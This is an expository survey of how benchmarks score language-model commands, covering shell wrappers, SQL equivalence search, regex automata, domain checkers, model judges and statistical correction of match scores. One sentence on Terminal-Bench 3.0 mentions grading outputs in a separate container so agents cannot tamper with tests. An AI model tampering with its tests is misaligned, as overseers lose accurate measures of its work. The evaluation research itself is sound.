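Many commands need something that a container doesn't have. Yang and colleagues left out commands that use `ssh` to reach another computer, `sudo` to gain administrator rights, or programs with a graphical interface. KaliBench's requests often refer to files and addresses that don't exist. A benchmark for the laboratory pump would need real pumps or a simulator that models them accurately, including any rounding.

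Making such an environment is slow, detailed work. To test commands that show who is logged in, Vo and colleagues had to edit the login record, which is normally empty in a container. To test deleting a user, they first had to create one. When a model's answer included `exit`, it ended the session before the test could check the result, so they had to run most commands in a separate shell.

Outside a benchmark, there is often no reference result to compare a query's output with. Arif and Singh (2026) point out in *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* that a company's users ask new questions that have no reference query, and that the evaluator may not have access to the database. Running a query can still show that it is invalid, but not whether a valid query answers the question.

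### Commands altered on the way to the shell

A correct command can also fail because the surrounding software changes it before it runs. Suppose a model writes the first of these commands, and a program inserts it into a wrapper that starts another shell:

```
echo 'Total: $5' > bill.txt

bash -c "echo 'Total: $5' > bill.txt"
```

The original command writes `Total: $5` to the file. In the wrapped version, an outer shell reads the text first and treats `$5` as a variable. The variable has no value, so the file contains only `Total:` and a space. Neither version produces an error.

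In *QuoteBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on 56 tasks, such as writing an exact text to a file or handling a file name full of unusual characters. Their tests inspect the final state, so any command that produces the correct one passes. They had each model write one set of commands for direct use and another after telling it about the wrapper, then ran both sets with and without the wrapper. The table shows the percentage of tasks that passed.

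| Model | For direct use: run directly | For direct use: run in wrapper | For wrapper: run in wrapper | For wrapper: run directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.6 | 30.4 | 91.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 28.6 | 89.3 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 30.4 | 89.3 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 | 25.0 | 80.4 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4 | 28.6 | 58.9 | 67.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 26.8 | 57.1 | 62.5 |
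| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.6 | 19.6 | 14.3 | 80.4 |

Putting the same commands in the wrapper lowered every model's score by 55 to 73 points. When the prompt mentioned the wrapper but gave no advice on handling it, six of the models recovered much of the loss and the other two did not improve.

An ordinary benchmark would miss most of the wrapper's effect. GPT-5.6-Sol scores 94.6% without a wrapper, 91.1% when it is told about one, and 30.4% when there is a wrapper it isn't told about. A benchmark might report only the first two scores, which make the wrapper look harmless. The wrapper can also change which model scores higher. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed one more task than GPT-5.6-Sol without the wrapper, but 18 fewer when both wrote commands for it.

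A developer who controls the wrapper can easily fix the problem by escaping each command, which means marking its special characters so that the outer shell does not interpret them. Escaping restored the original result for all 448 commands (56 from each of the eight models). Saving each command as a temporary script and running the script worked equally well.

The tasks focus on difficult text by design, so these losses don't measure how often wrappers break commands in everyday use. But the wrapper also lowered scores by 29 to 57 points on the 14 tasks with harmless text. Sending the commands through a real `ssh` connection gave almost exactly the same results as the artificial wrapper.

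In a benchmark, such a wrapper causes false negatives by breaking correct commands before they run. Exact match avoids this problem because it compares the text before anything can alter it, but for the same reason it can't be used to detect commands that will fail in a product. An execution score is a good guide to how commands will run in a product only if the benchmark sends them to the shell in the same way.

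A benchmark also can't rely on exit codes to detect failed commands. A program returns an exit code when it finishes, and zero normally means success. In QuoteBench, 23% to 47% of failed runs returned zero, depending on the group of runs.

### Testing a network instead of its commands

Running the commands is a good way to score network configuration because many different commands can produce the same network. *A Framework to Evaluate LLM Agents for Network Configuration* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called NetConfBench. The paper is a working draft, not a standard, on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

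NetConfBench has 40 tasks on routing, security and traffic priorities. The network emulator GNS3 runs router manufacturers' own software. The model can inspect the emulated network, enter commands and read any error messages. The benchmark then tests, for example, which route traffic takes or whether a filter blocks it. The main score is the share of tests that pass.

The benchmark also compares the commands with a reference, but only to help diagnose failures. It extracts the commands that changed each device's configuration, ignores arbitrary choices such as the name of a rule, and calculates F1. A model that passes all the tests counts as correct even if its F1 is low.

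If a model passes the tests with commands very different from the reference, the benchmark adds its solution to the list of references, so nobody has to think of every alternative in advance. But if a test is too weak, a wrong configuration could pass, become a reference, and raise the F1 of later models that make the same mistake.

A test can also be too strict, as an example in the draft shows. One reference sets up a route by giving the address of the next router, 192.0.2.2, while an alternative reference gives the outgoing interface, `Serial0/0`. The sample test passes only if the routing table shows 192.0.2.2 as the next address. A Cisco router normally lists the second kind of route as "directly connected", without that address, so the test would reject a solution that the draft presents as valid. Sending traffic and checking where it goes would avoid this problem.

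### How current agent benchmarks judge the result

Benchmarks for agents that work in a terminal have mostly stopped comparing commands, because a long task can involve hundreds of them. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes 89 tasks, each with its own environment, a human-written solution that shows the task is possible, and a set of tests that check the result. An agent passes a task only if every test succeeds, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a description of how to run the benchmark.

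These tests need maintenance, however. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) announced fixes to 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine had broken because something on the internet had changed, and eight gave at least one valid approach too little time or computing power to finish reliably. In others, the instructions did not match the tests. For example, one task specified a PostgreSQL query, but its tests required a different form of SQL. After the fixes, one agent's score rose by 12.1%.

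When an agent finishes, Terminal-Bench 3.0 copies the files it produced into a different container and tests them there. This makes it harder for the agent to tamper with the tests. It also lets the organisers correct a faulty test and grade the saved files again without rerunning the agent.

Version 4.0 fixed another 19 tasks and removed eight. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions by how a change affects old results. If the task or its environment changes, agents must run again. If only the tests change, regrading the saved files is enough, and if only the documentation changes, the old scores remain valid.

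## Scoring meaning without running the command

In some notations, a program can prove from the text alone that two commands give the same result in every situation. Running the commands shows only that they do so in the situations tested.

### Regular expressions

A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. Programs use these patterns to search text, for example to find every line that contains a date. The following two both describe a list of digits with commas between them, such as `4` or `4,7,1`:

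```
[0-9](,[0-9])*
([0-9],)*[0-9]
```

Here `[0-9]` stands for any digit, and the star means that the part in parentheses may occur any number of times, including zero. The patterns match infinitely many strings, so nobody can prove them equivalent by trying examples. But a program can convert each one into a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one character at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The first expression gives this automaton:

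| State | May the string end here? | Next character is a digit | Next character is a comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no | go to "after a digit" | reject |
| After a digit | yes | reject | go to "after a comma" |
| After a comma | no | go to "after a digit" | reject |

The rows for "start" and "after a comma" are identical, so the program can merge these states without changing which strings the automaton accepts, leaving two states. The second expression produces the same two-state automaton because it returns to the start state after each comma, so the two expressions are equivalent.

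Comparing minimal automata works for regular expressions in general because each set of strings that a regular expression can describe has only one minimal automaton, apart from the names of the states, as *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages* (2009) explains. The minimal automaton is therefore an ideal canonical form, since two expressions share it exactly when they match the same strings.

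*Neural Generation of Regular Expressions from Natural Language with Minimal Domain Knowledge* (Locascio, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) scored its models this way so that `(a|b)` and `(b|a)` would count as the same answer. *InfeRE* (2023) reports both this score and plain-text exact match for the same task. The difference between the two scores is the exact share of outputs that plain-text matching rejects only because of notation. For most other languages, researchers can only estimate that share.

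An equivalence check can still reject a reasonable answer when the request is ambiguous. Locascio and colleagues generated their 10,000 expressions from a grammar that describes `x{1,N}` as "x, at most N times". If the request asks for the word "dog" at most three times, the reference is `(dog){1,3}`. A model could reasonably write `(dog){0,3}`, since zero is also at most three. Only the model's version accepts an empty string, so the automata differ and the answer is marked wrong.

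The conversion can also be slow. *On the computational complexity of JavaScript regex matching* (2026) cites a classic result that deciding whether two traditional regular expressions are equivalent is PSPACE-complete. Every known method can take exponentially longer as the expressions grow, though this should rarely matter for the short expressions in a benchmark.

Newer regular expression features are a bigger problem. Many programming languages allow backreferences, which match a copy of earlier text. For example, `(.*)\1` matches any text that occurs twice in a row. An automaton can't represent this pattern because its fixed number of states can't store text of unlimited length.

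*Lost in Translation?* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with Dynatrace Pattern Language, a notation for extracting information from log files. No algorithm converts its patterns into automata, so the researchers used random strings to check each pattern that a model had translated from a regular expression. They generated strings that the original accepts and others that it rejects, then tested whether the translation gave the same results. Matching results are good evidence that the translation is correct but don't prove it. If the translation allowed at most 50 digits where the original had no limit, only a string with more than 50 digits would reveal the mistake.

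### Why no program can do this for all of Bash

Bash is Turing-complete, meaning that it can express any calculation a computer can do. Lin and colleagues point out that the equivalence of two Bash commands is therefore undecidable: no program can give the right verdict on every pair. To see why, take any script that only calculates something, call it `job`, and compare these commands:

```
job > /dev/null; echo done
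echo done
```

If one command runs a script, discards its output and then prints "done", and another only prints "done", the two have the same effect only if the script eventually finishes. If the script runs forever, the first command never prints anything. A program that could always determine whether two commands are equivalent could therefore also determine whether any given script will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

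Undecidability means that a checker that is never wrong must leave some pairs undecided, but many pairs are still easy to judge, such as `rm -rf old` and `rm -fr old`. The undecidability argument may not apply to the one-line commands in NL2Bash, which contain no loops. The main obstacle for those commands is practical, because proving anything about a command that combines `find`, `sort` and `head` would first require a formal description of what each program does with each of its flags.

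### Searching for a database that separates two queries

The equivalence of SQL queries is also undecidable in general, but a program can settle it for databases up to a fixed size. *SpotIt* does this by turning two queries into constraints and searching for a small database on which their results differ. The paper illustrates the method with a table `R` and these queries:

```
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1
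SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2
```

The search has four steps:

1. Suppose that the table has one row, and write *x* for its unknown `id`, a whole number.
2. Describe both results. The first query returns *x* if *x* > 1 and nothing otherwise. The second returns *x* if *x* > 2 and nothing otherwise.
3. Require the results to differ.
4. Give these constraints to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy all of them.

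The results differ only if exactly one of the queries returns the row:

(*x* > 1 and *x* ≤ 2) or (*x* ≤ 1 and *x* > 2)

Only 2 satisfies the first half, and no number satisfies the second. A table whose single row has an `id` of 2 therefore distinguishes the queries, because the first returns 2 and the second returns nothing. An ordinary test database with no row with that `id` would not reveal the difference.

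Some of the constraints only approximate how SQL behaves, so the program runs both queries on the database it finds to confirm that the results differ. In the experiments, 93% to 96% of the databases passed this check. If the solver shows that one row per table can't make the results differ, the program allows two rows per table, and so on up to five. Successful searches took less than four seconds on average.

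The researchers applied this method to ten systems' answers to 1,533 BIRD questions. They compared a query with its reference only if the query had passed BIRD's official test. When they found a database that exposed a difference, they also tested the other systems' queries on it. The table shows the six systems that ranked highest on the official test, with ranks in brackets.

| System | Official test | After the search |
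|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL (32B) | 71.3% (1) | 57.8% (4) |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% (2) | 59.1% (1) |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% (3) | 55.0% (6) |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% (4) | 59.0% (2) |
| CSC-SQL (7B) | 69.2% (5) | 58.0% (3) |
| RSL-SQL | 67.7% (6) | 55.8% (5) |

The paper's introduction gives the fall in accuracy as 11.3% to 14.2% across the ten systems, while its detailed results give 10.2 to 14.3 percentage points. All six systems in the table changed rank, and the other four kept theirs. Some of these changes depend on small differences in score, such as the two questions that separate the new first and second places.

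The researchers examined 50 of the differences for CSC-SQL (32B) and attributed 26% to the generated query, 10% to an ambiguous question and the remaining 64% to the reference. If that sample is typical, wrong queries account for only about 3.5 points of this system's 13.5-point fall, and the fall overstates how many of its answers had passed by luck.

One faulty reference was for a question about the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. It should have excluded patients whose result was `-` or `+-`, but its condition was

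```
WHERE T2.rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

The database treats the text after `OR` as a separate condition that is always false, so the query excludes `-` but keeps `+-`. The error didn't show up on BIRD's own database because the reference query and a correct query returned the same date of birth.

On 36 questions, the queries from all ten systems passed the official test but turned out to differ from the reference. The researchers found that the reference was faulty in 31 of these cases, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in only two. The search is therefore at least as useful for finding bad references as for scoring models. It also makes reference answers easier to audit, because it supplies a tiny database that shows what is wrong.

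The method also misses some differences between queries. For example, a query that returns the first 10 rows of a table and one that returns the first 20 give the same result on every table with five rows or fewer. The researchers found few additional differences when they allowed more than three rows, so the row limit probably matters less than the SQL features the program can't handle. If the program doesn't support a query or runs out of time, the query still counts as passing.

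The program supported 94% to 97% of the query pairs on BIRD. On Spider 2.0, it could check only about 29 of the 57 GPT-5 queries that had passed the official test, and it found a difference in eight of those. This lowered GPT-5's score from 42.2% to 36.3%, and the score might have fallen further if the program had been able to check the rest.

### Checkers for one language

Many specialised notations come with software that can test what a piece of text means, because the people who use the notation need such a test themselves. Zhou and colleagues built DSL-Bench around these domain checkers, with one for each of its 18 languages. Three examples show how different they are:

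| Language | What the model writes | How the checker decides |
|---|---|---|
| SMILES | A molecule | It converts the output and the reference to canonical form and compares the molecules |
| Verilog | A digital circuit | It simulates the circuit and tests its behaviour |
| Lean | A mathematical proof | It verifies the proof and rejects any that skip a step |

SMILES describes a molecule by listing its atoms, usually without the hydrogen. `CCO` and `OCC` are both ethanol, written from opposite ends, while `COC` has the same atoms but is dimethyl ether. If the reference were `CCO`, a plain-text comparison would wrongly reject `OCC`, and a comparison that ignored order would wrongly accept `COC`. The checker compares the molecules, so it accepts `OCC` and rejects `COC`.

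The Verilog checker accepts any design that behaves correctly in the simulation, whether or not it resembles a reference circuit. The design could still fail on an input that the simulation didn't include. Lean's checker doesn't have that weakness. If a task fixes the theorem in advance, any proof that Lean accepts is correct, however little it resembles the reference. If the model also has to translate the theorem from English, Lean can't check whether the translation is faithful.

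DSL-Bench's average pass rates, 31.37% for syntax and 11.64% for meaning, come from five small or medium-sized Qwen and Ministral models, plus DeepSeek-v3.2 and GLM-4.7. Zhou and colleagues left out closed commercial models, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because of their cost and because companies change them, which makes results hard to reproduce.

Correctness varied widely between languages, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek-v3.2 got 68% of the Verilog tasks right, but none of the tested models got any tasks right in three of the other languages. The choice of language accounted for 77% of the variation in correctness, and the choice of model for only 8%.

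Some of the variation between languages could come from the checkers rather than the difficulty of the tasks. Only 11 of the 18 checkers fully execute the output or test it in an equivalent way. Others inspect its structure, which has some of the same problems as matching. For behaviour trees, which control robots, the checker examines how the model arranged the robot's actions and conditions and how data passes between them. The average score was 0.73%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to models assembling the parts wrongly, but a strict structural check could also reject a working tree that is arranged differently.

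They checked 20 outputs per language by hand to see whether the verdicts matched the tasks. That sample is enough to catch a badly broken checker but not to measure its accuracy. Even if all 20 verdicts were right, a checker could be wrong almost 14% of the time (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for a random sample).

### Game commands with many valid answers

Sometimes a checker can't test whether an answer is right because the task has no single goal. *Does Reasoning Help LLM Agents Play Dungeons and Dragons?* (Delafuente, Honraopatil and Martin, 2025) asked models to choose a player's next action in the role-playing game and write it as a command for Avrae, a program that runs the game in an online chat. For example, `!cast 'fire bolt' -t BA3` casts the spell Fire Bolt at the character BA3.

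The researchers had the command that the real player chose in each situation, but a player with several weapons, a dozen spells and several possible targets has many valid moves. They therefore added two checks that don't depend on the player's choice:

- **Format Check** tests whether the command follows Avrae's syntax.
- **Reference Check** tests whether the character has the weapon or spell and whether the target is in the game. Despite its name, it compares the command with the state of the game, not with a reference command.

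In one situation, a badly wounded witch named Cressida had a dagger and a long list of spells. The real player cast Dissonant Whispers at an enemy. One model wrote `!attack Dagger -t Hylga`. Exact match would score this command 0, even though it is a possible move, because Cressida has a dagger and Hylga is in the game.

The study tested two models with 8 billion parameters on 4,071 situations, using five versions of the prompt. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with three of them:

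| Prompt | Format Check | Reference Check | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format for attacks, with an example | 98.8% | 55% | 0.0017 |
| Formats for attacks and spells, with examples and instructions to use available ones | 99.5% | 92% | 0.0023 |
| Format for attacks only, without an example | 98.1% | 62% | 0.0030 |

Reference Check scores improve greatly when the prompt explains how to cast spells and tells the model to choose from what the character has. BLEU, which compares the output with the player's command, is close to zero for every prompt and is highest for one that produced far fewer usable commands. Format Check scores are nearly perfect for every prompt, so they would not have shown the improvement either.

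A command to attack a teammate or heal an enemy could pass both checks without being sensible. The checks measure whether a command is possible, so they are better at detecting bad commands than good ones.

The checks might also reject commands that work. Players abbreviate names, as in `!cast diss` for Dissonant Whispers, and a check that requires full names would reject those commands. Running the checks on the players' commands would show how often this happens, but Delafuente and colleagues don't report that test.

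### A model judge tied to a reference call

A language model can judge commands in notations that have no formal checker. It can recognise that "NYC" and "New York" are the same city without a list of aliases. But it may accept any command that looks reasonable. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by having the judge compare each tool call with a reference call instead of asking it whether the call is good.

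Their benchmark has 3,000 requests in Chinese. Of these, 2,500 require one or more tool calls, and in the other 500 the model should refrain from calling a particular tool or any tool at all. The judge, GPT-5.2, receives the request, the model's calls and the reference calls, and works in three stages:

1. Compare the names of the tools, which must be identical. Record any missing or extra tools.
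2. Set aside calls that have no arguments to compare.
3. For each remaining pair, decide whether the arguments mean the same thing in the context of the request, and give a short reason.

In the last stage, the judge may accept different names for the same thing, different formats and equivalent numbers. It must be strict about time, so a range of several days doesn't match a single date. It may use the request to interpret the arguments, but not to add requirements missing from the reference. A request that requires tools counts as a success only if the model called all of them with the right arguments.

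This design allows for differences in notation but still treats each request as having one right answer. For "Deliver 50 ml with pump 2", the judge should accept "ten minutes" in place of 10, but it should reject a rate of 10 with a duration of 5 if the reference has a rate of 5 and a duration of 10. It also rejects a different tool that would do the job equally well. A wrong reference does as much harm as it does under exact match.

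To validate the judge, Xu and colleagues had three people review 300 of its verdicts. The table shows how often each reviewer agreed.

| Judge's verdict | Cases | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| Missing call | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unwanted call | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong arguments | 100 | 93% | 92% | 88% |
| **All** | **300** | **96%** | **97%** | **94.3%** |

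The overall agreement overstates how well the judge assesses arguments, because it includes verdicts on missing and unwanted calls, which an ordinary program could reach by comparing names. On the 200 verdicts that required judging arguments, agreement was 91.5% to 95.5%. The reviewers were also checking the judge's verdicts rather than scoring the calls independently, which may have made them more likely to agree.

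In this sample, the reviewers disagreed with only 1% to 5% of the judge's "correct" verdicts but with 7% to 12% of its "wrong arguments" verdicts. Although model judges are usually criticized for leniency, this one doesn't seem especially lenient when it has a reference to follow. A judge with looser instructions can behave differently. In Tagliaferro and colleagues' factory scenario, for example, the judge accepted every valid query that differed from the reference.

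Judges can also be too strict when they have little information. GPT-4, for instance, wrongly rejected about half of Westenfelder and colleagues' pairs of equivalent Bash commands when it couldn't see their outputs.

A judge might be lenient only towards models like itself. Xu and colleagues used one OpenAI model to judge another, GPT-5.4, which had the lowest rate of wrong arguments of the five models they tested. But GPT-5.4 also missed the most calls, and a call that a model never makes can't have wrong arguments. GPT-5.4 got the arguments wrong in 26% of the requests for which it called every required tool, compared with 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures show no sign of favouritism, although they can't rule it out.

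Critics also object that the judge may give different verdicts on the same call when run twice. Xu and colleagues kept the judge's prompt and settings fixed for every model, but they don't report repeating the judging on the same outputs, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Changes in a judge's verdicts from one run to the next probably have little effect on an average over many requests. Suppose that 3% of verdicts change, equally often in each direction. A score based on 2,500 requests would then typically move by about a third of a point, and one based on 100 requests by about 1.7 points. The changes matter more when individual verdicts are used, for example when the judge decides which of two answers to reward in training. Switching judges can shift every score in the same direction, and a larger test doesn't average that out. Researchers who switch therefore have to rescore the old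 outputs before they can compare them with new ones.

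## Correcting a match score and deciding when it suffices

A match score can be far below the share of commands that are right. Anyone who knows how often the matching rule rejects right commands and accepts wrong ones can estimate that share from the score, using a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests.

### From score to accuracy

Write *a* for the model's true accuracy (the share of its commands that are correct), *r* for the metric's recall, and *s* for the share of wrong commands that the metric rejects. The metric accepts a share *r* of the correct commands and a share 1 − *s* of the wrong ones, so

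score = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *s*).

Suppose *a* is 0.80, *r* is 0.40 and *s* is 0.99. Of 1,000 commands, 800 are correct. The metric accepts 320 of the 800 correct ones and 2 of the 200 wrong ones. The score is 0.322, although the model is right 80% of the time.

Solving the equation for *a* gives

*a* = (score + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1),

which in the example is 0.312 / 0.39, or 0.80. This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of a screening test.

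In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) describe two ways the estimator can fail. If *r* + *s* equals 1, the metric accepts right and wrong commands equally often, so the score contains no information about accuracy. The formula can also give a result below 0 or above 1, which means *r* and *s* don't fit the score. With the values above, a model that was always wrong would score about 0.01 and a perfect one about 0.40. A score of 0.50 on a large test would therefore show that at least one of the two values was wrong for that model.

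A metric's errors can also raise a score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the score is too high whenever true accuracy is below

(1 − *s*) / ((1 − *s*) + (1 − *r*)).

That threshold is 75% for a lenient model judge with *r* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.7. It is 1.6% for the strict match in the example, so the match score understates the accuracy of any model worth using.

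### When the better model scores lower

If every model had the same *r* and *s*, match scores would at least rank models correctly. But recall depends on how closely a model's habits resemble those of the reference writers. Suppose that *s* is 1, so the score is simply *a* × *r*:

| Model | True accuracy | Metric recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| B | 70% | 0.60 | 0.42 |

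Model A is better but scores ten points lower. It would need a recall above 0.525 to overtake B.

The same arithmetic can make fine-tuning look more useful than it is. If training on a benchmark's examples leaves accuracy at 0.7 but raises recall from 0.5 to 0.8, the match score rises from 0.35 to 0.56.

Recall does differ this much between models. Ascoli and colleagues report the errors of exact set match separately for each system they tested on Spider. If we treat their own metric, ETM, as the truth, exact set match had a recall of about 0.95 for CodeS, a model fine-tuned on Spider's training data, but only 0.70 for C3, which prompted ChatGPT without examples. On the development questions, SuperSQL scored 8.4 points below the fine-tuned RESDSQL under exact set match but 0.2 points above it under ETM. These systems are old, but any comparison between a model trained on a benchmark's examples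 and one that wasn't carries the same risk.

### Estimating the metric's errors by hand

Estimating *r* and *s* takes a sample of commands that people have checked:

1. Draw a random sample of each model's commands, including both matches and mismatches.
2. Have people judge each command from the request and the manual, without seeing the reference or the metric's verdict.
3. Divide the number of correct commands that matched by the number of correct commands. This gives *r*.
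4. Divide the number of wrong commands that did not match by the number of wrong commands. This gives *s*.

The verdict is hidden because people tend to agree with one they have seen. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own labels. When the reference is hidden, a wrong reference counts as an error of the metric, as it should.

The sample also has to be random. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied a program that flagged unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. In one condition, a reference rater confirmed 63% of the program's flags in a sample chosen to include many hard cases, but 97% in a balanced random sample. KaliBench's human review started from the strongest model's failures, so it couldn't have measured recall.

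Small samples make the correction unreliable. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the figure, and the estimate of *s* came from only 32 people. In the study of recommenders, *s* was estimated from three labels for one catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

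Low recall makes this worse, because the formula divides by *r* + *s* − 1. In the first example that is 0.39, so any error in the numerator grows by a factor of 2.6. There are two simpler ways to use the same checked commands. One is to ignore the metric and report the share of the random sample that is correct. The other is to check matches and mismatches separately:

*a* = score × (share of matches that are correct) + (1 − score) × (share of mismatches that are correct).

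The table gives the approximate 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for the model with 80% accuracy and a score of 0.322. It assumes a large test set. In the last column, three quarters of the checked commands are mismatches.

| Commands checked | Rogan-Gladen | Share correct in the sample | Matches and mismatches separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±31 | ±11 | ±10 |
| 200 | ±16 | ±5.5 | ±5.0 |
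| 800 | ±7.8 | ±2.8 | ±2.5 |

The well-known correction is therefore the worst of the three for a metric with recall this low. Lee and colleagues compare it with human checking alone and find that it helps only if the automatic scorer is good. By their formula, when *r* and *s* are equal, both must be above about 0.85, and even then the correction does better than human checking alone only for models of middling accuracy. None of the seven model judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, met the condition.

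An advantage of the Rogan-Gladen formula is that *r* and *s* can come from an earlier sample. Lee and colleagues show that it stays valid even if the new model's accuracy differs from the old one's, as long as *r* and *s* haven't changed. Assuming they haven't is risky for exact match. Using the same *r* and *s* for every model also can't correct a wrong ranking, because it rescales all the scores in the same way and leaves their order unchanged.

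*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which a model judge graded answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates widened the false gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model gave a difference close to zero, but the interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful. No correction formula can make up for the judge being barely better than chance at grading Gemma's answers.

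### The case for exact match

Exact match works best when the notation gives a model few ways to write a command, as with the closed command set of Apple's Voice Control. Even then, a request can have more than one correct command. For example, bolding and underlining would both satisfy "make this word stand out".

A complete canonical form, such as the minimal automaton of a regular expression, also helps, but not if the request has two reasonable readings.

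Matching is also attractive for commands that shouldn't be run during a test, such as ones that attack a server or make a payment. But a benchmark can often run them in a simulated environment instead. *SCCGBench* (2026), which tests code that calls web services, replaces the Python libraries that send requests with imitations, so the code runs without a network, passwords or charges. This is better than comparing the code's text, because two programs that build the same request in different ways both pass. However, an imitation can't show what the real service would have done. The test is still a form of matching, since it checks whether the finished request reaches the right interface.

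Repeatability is an advantage of match scoring over a model judge. *Notation Matters* (2026), a comparison of data formats for AI agents, calls the Berkeley leaderboard the most reproducible of its four benchmarks because a fixed program compares each call with a reference. But if the program always rejects a correct alternative, rerunning the test won't reveal the error, and adding similar requests won't average it out.

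Exact match takes little effort to run, which matters most in training. This is a much weaker reason to use it in a published evaluation. If checking a command takes three minutes, checking 200 takes ten hours, which is little compared with the work of building a benchmark.

Sometimes a uniform style is a requirement, and a mismatch in style is then a real fault. *PEC-Home* (2026), a benchmark for smart-home commands, reports a lenient score for whether the operations are right and a strict one that also requires the correct format, since other software has to read the output. Companies also have conventions, and Arif and Singh mention standard column names and default filters, such as one that keeps only active records. Even so, it's usually better to score style separately, because a program can often fix the format of a correct command but can't fix a wrong one. *PEC-Home* takes this view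 of its own format errors.

Unlike a closed notation or a complete request, low cost and repeatability make a match score more convenient but no more accurate.

### A robot benchmark where matching comes close to correctness

*Natural-Language to Nav2* (Chae, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets warehouse staff give operating rules to mobile robots. Nav2 is widely used open-source navigation software. An operator might say "Go to waypoint 6 via Zone B, but do not use Zone A", and a language model turns this into a JSON policy with separate fields for destinations, zones to pass through, zones to avoid, the penalty for crossing a zone, distances to keep from people, and rules for events such as a fire alarm.

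A validator, an ordinary program, rejects malformed or self-contradictory policies. The benchmark then compares each accepted policy with a reference. Destinations must be in the right order, but the rules can be in any order. The program converts durations to minutes. A policy fails if it omits, changes or adds anything the robot would act on.

The test has 150 commands, covering ten intentions in five styles of wording, with three variants per style. The last column gives the matching rule's lowest possible recall, assuming the policies it accepted are right.

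| Method | Accepted and matched | Accepted but did not match | Rejected | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written parser | 44 | 101 | 5 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 107 | 20 | 23 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 10 | 18 | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 141 | 7 | 2 | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 142 | 3 | 5 | 98% |

Even if all three of Qwen3.5-9B's mismatched policies were acceptable, the rule would have identified 142 of 145 correct policies. The true recall is probably higher, because two of the three are clearly wrong. One skips a required stop, and the other leaves out a zone that the robot should avoid. The third adds an instruction to stay 1.5 metres away from people, which some operators might accept but which could change the robot's route.

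The rule against additions is stricter than necessary in such a case, but dropping it would be worse because additions can change the route. Llama once added a trip to the map coordinates (0, 0) after the requested destination. Of the 40 mismatched policies that the four language models produced, 25 contained an unrequested restriction or zone to pass through. Such additions can force a detour or block the route.

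Matching works well here because the design removes most of the alternative ways to write the same policy. The model receives the zone and waypoint names, so it doesn't have to invent coordinates, and 15 examples show it how to use the fields. Most requirements belong in one field. The validator also cleans up policies before the comparison. In one case it removed a repeated destination from Llama's output, which turned a mismatch into a match.

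The main weakness is that the same team wrote the prompt, the examples, the references and, with help from AI, the commands. Real operators might give vaguer commands. "Keep out of the loading crew's way" could mean closing a zone or penalizing routes through it, and the exact-match rule would accept only the version in the reference. The score also measures only the policy, which restricts the robot's planned route but not its local steering, so a correct policy doesn't guarantee that the robot will follow it.

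### Choosing and reporting a metric

*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, concludes that no single metric is enough and that the right combination depends on what the system is for. For a command benchmark, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Take a sample of requests and have someone write a second correct command for each. If many of these differ from the reference in more than notation, plan for a second check from the start.
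2. Write the canonical form from the manual. Test it on pairs that it should merge, such as `-r` and `--rate` for the pump, and on pairs that it should keep apart, such as `ls -r` and `ls -R`.
3. Score every output, and count invalid commands and refusals separately.
4. For each model, check a random sample of mismatches by hand, along with a smaller sample of matches to catch wrong references.
5. If almost none of the mismatches are correct, keep the match score. Otherwise, put all the mismatches through a costlier check, such as running the commands or using a model judge.

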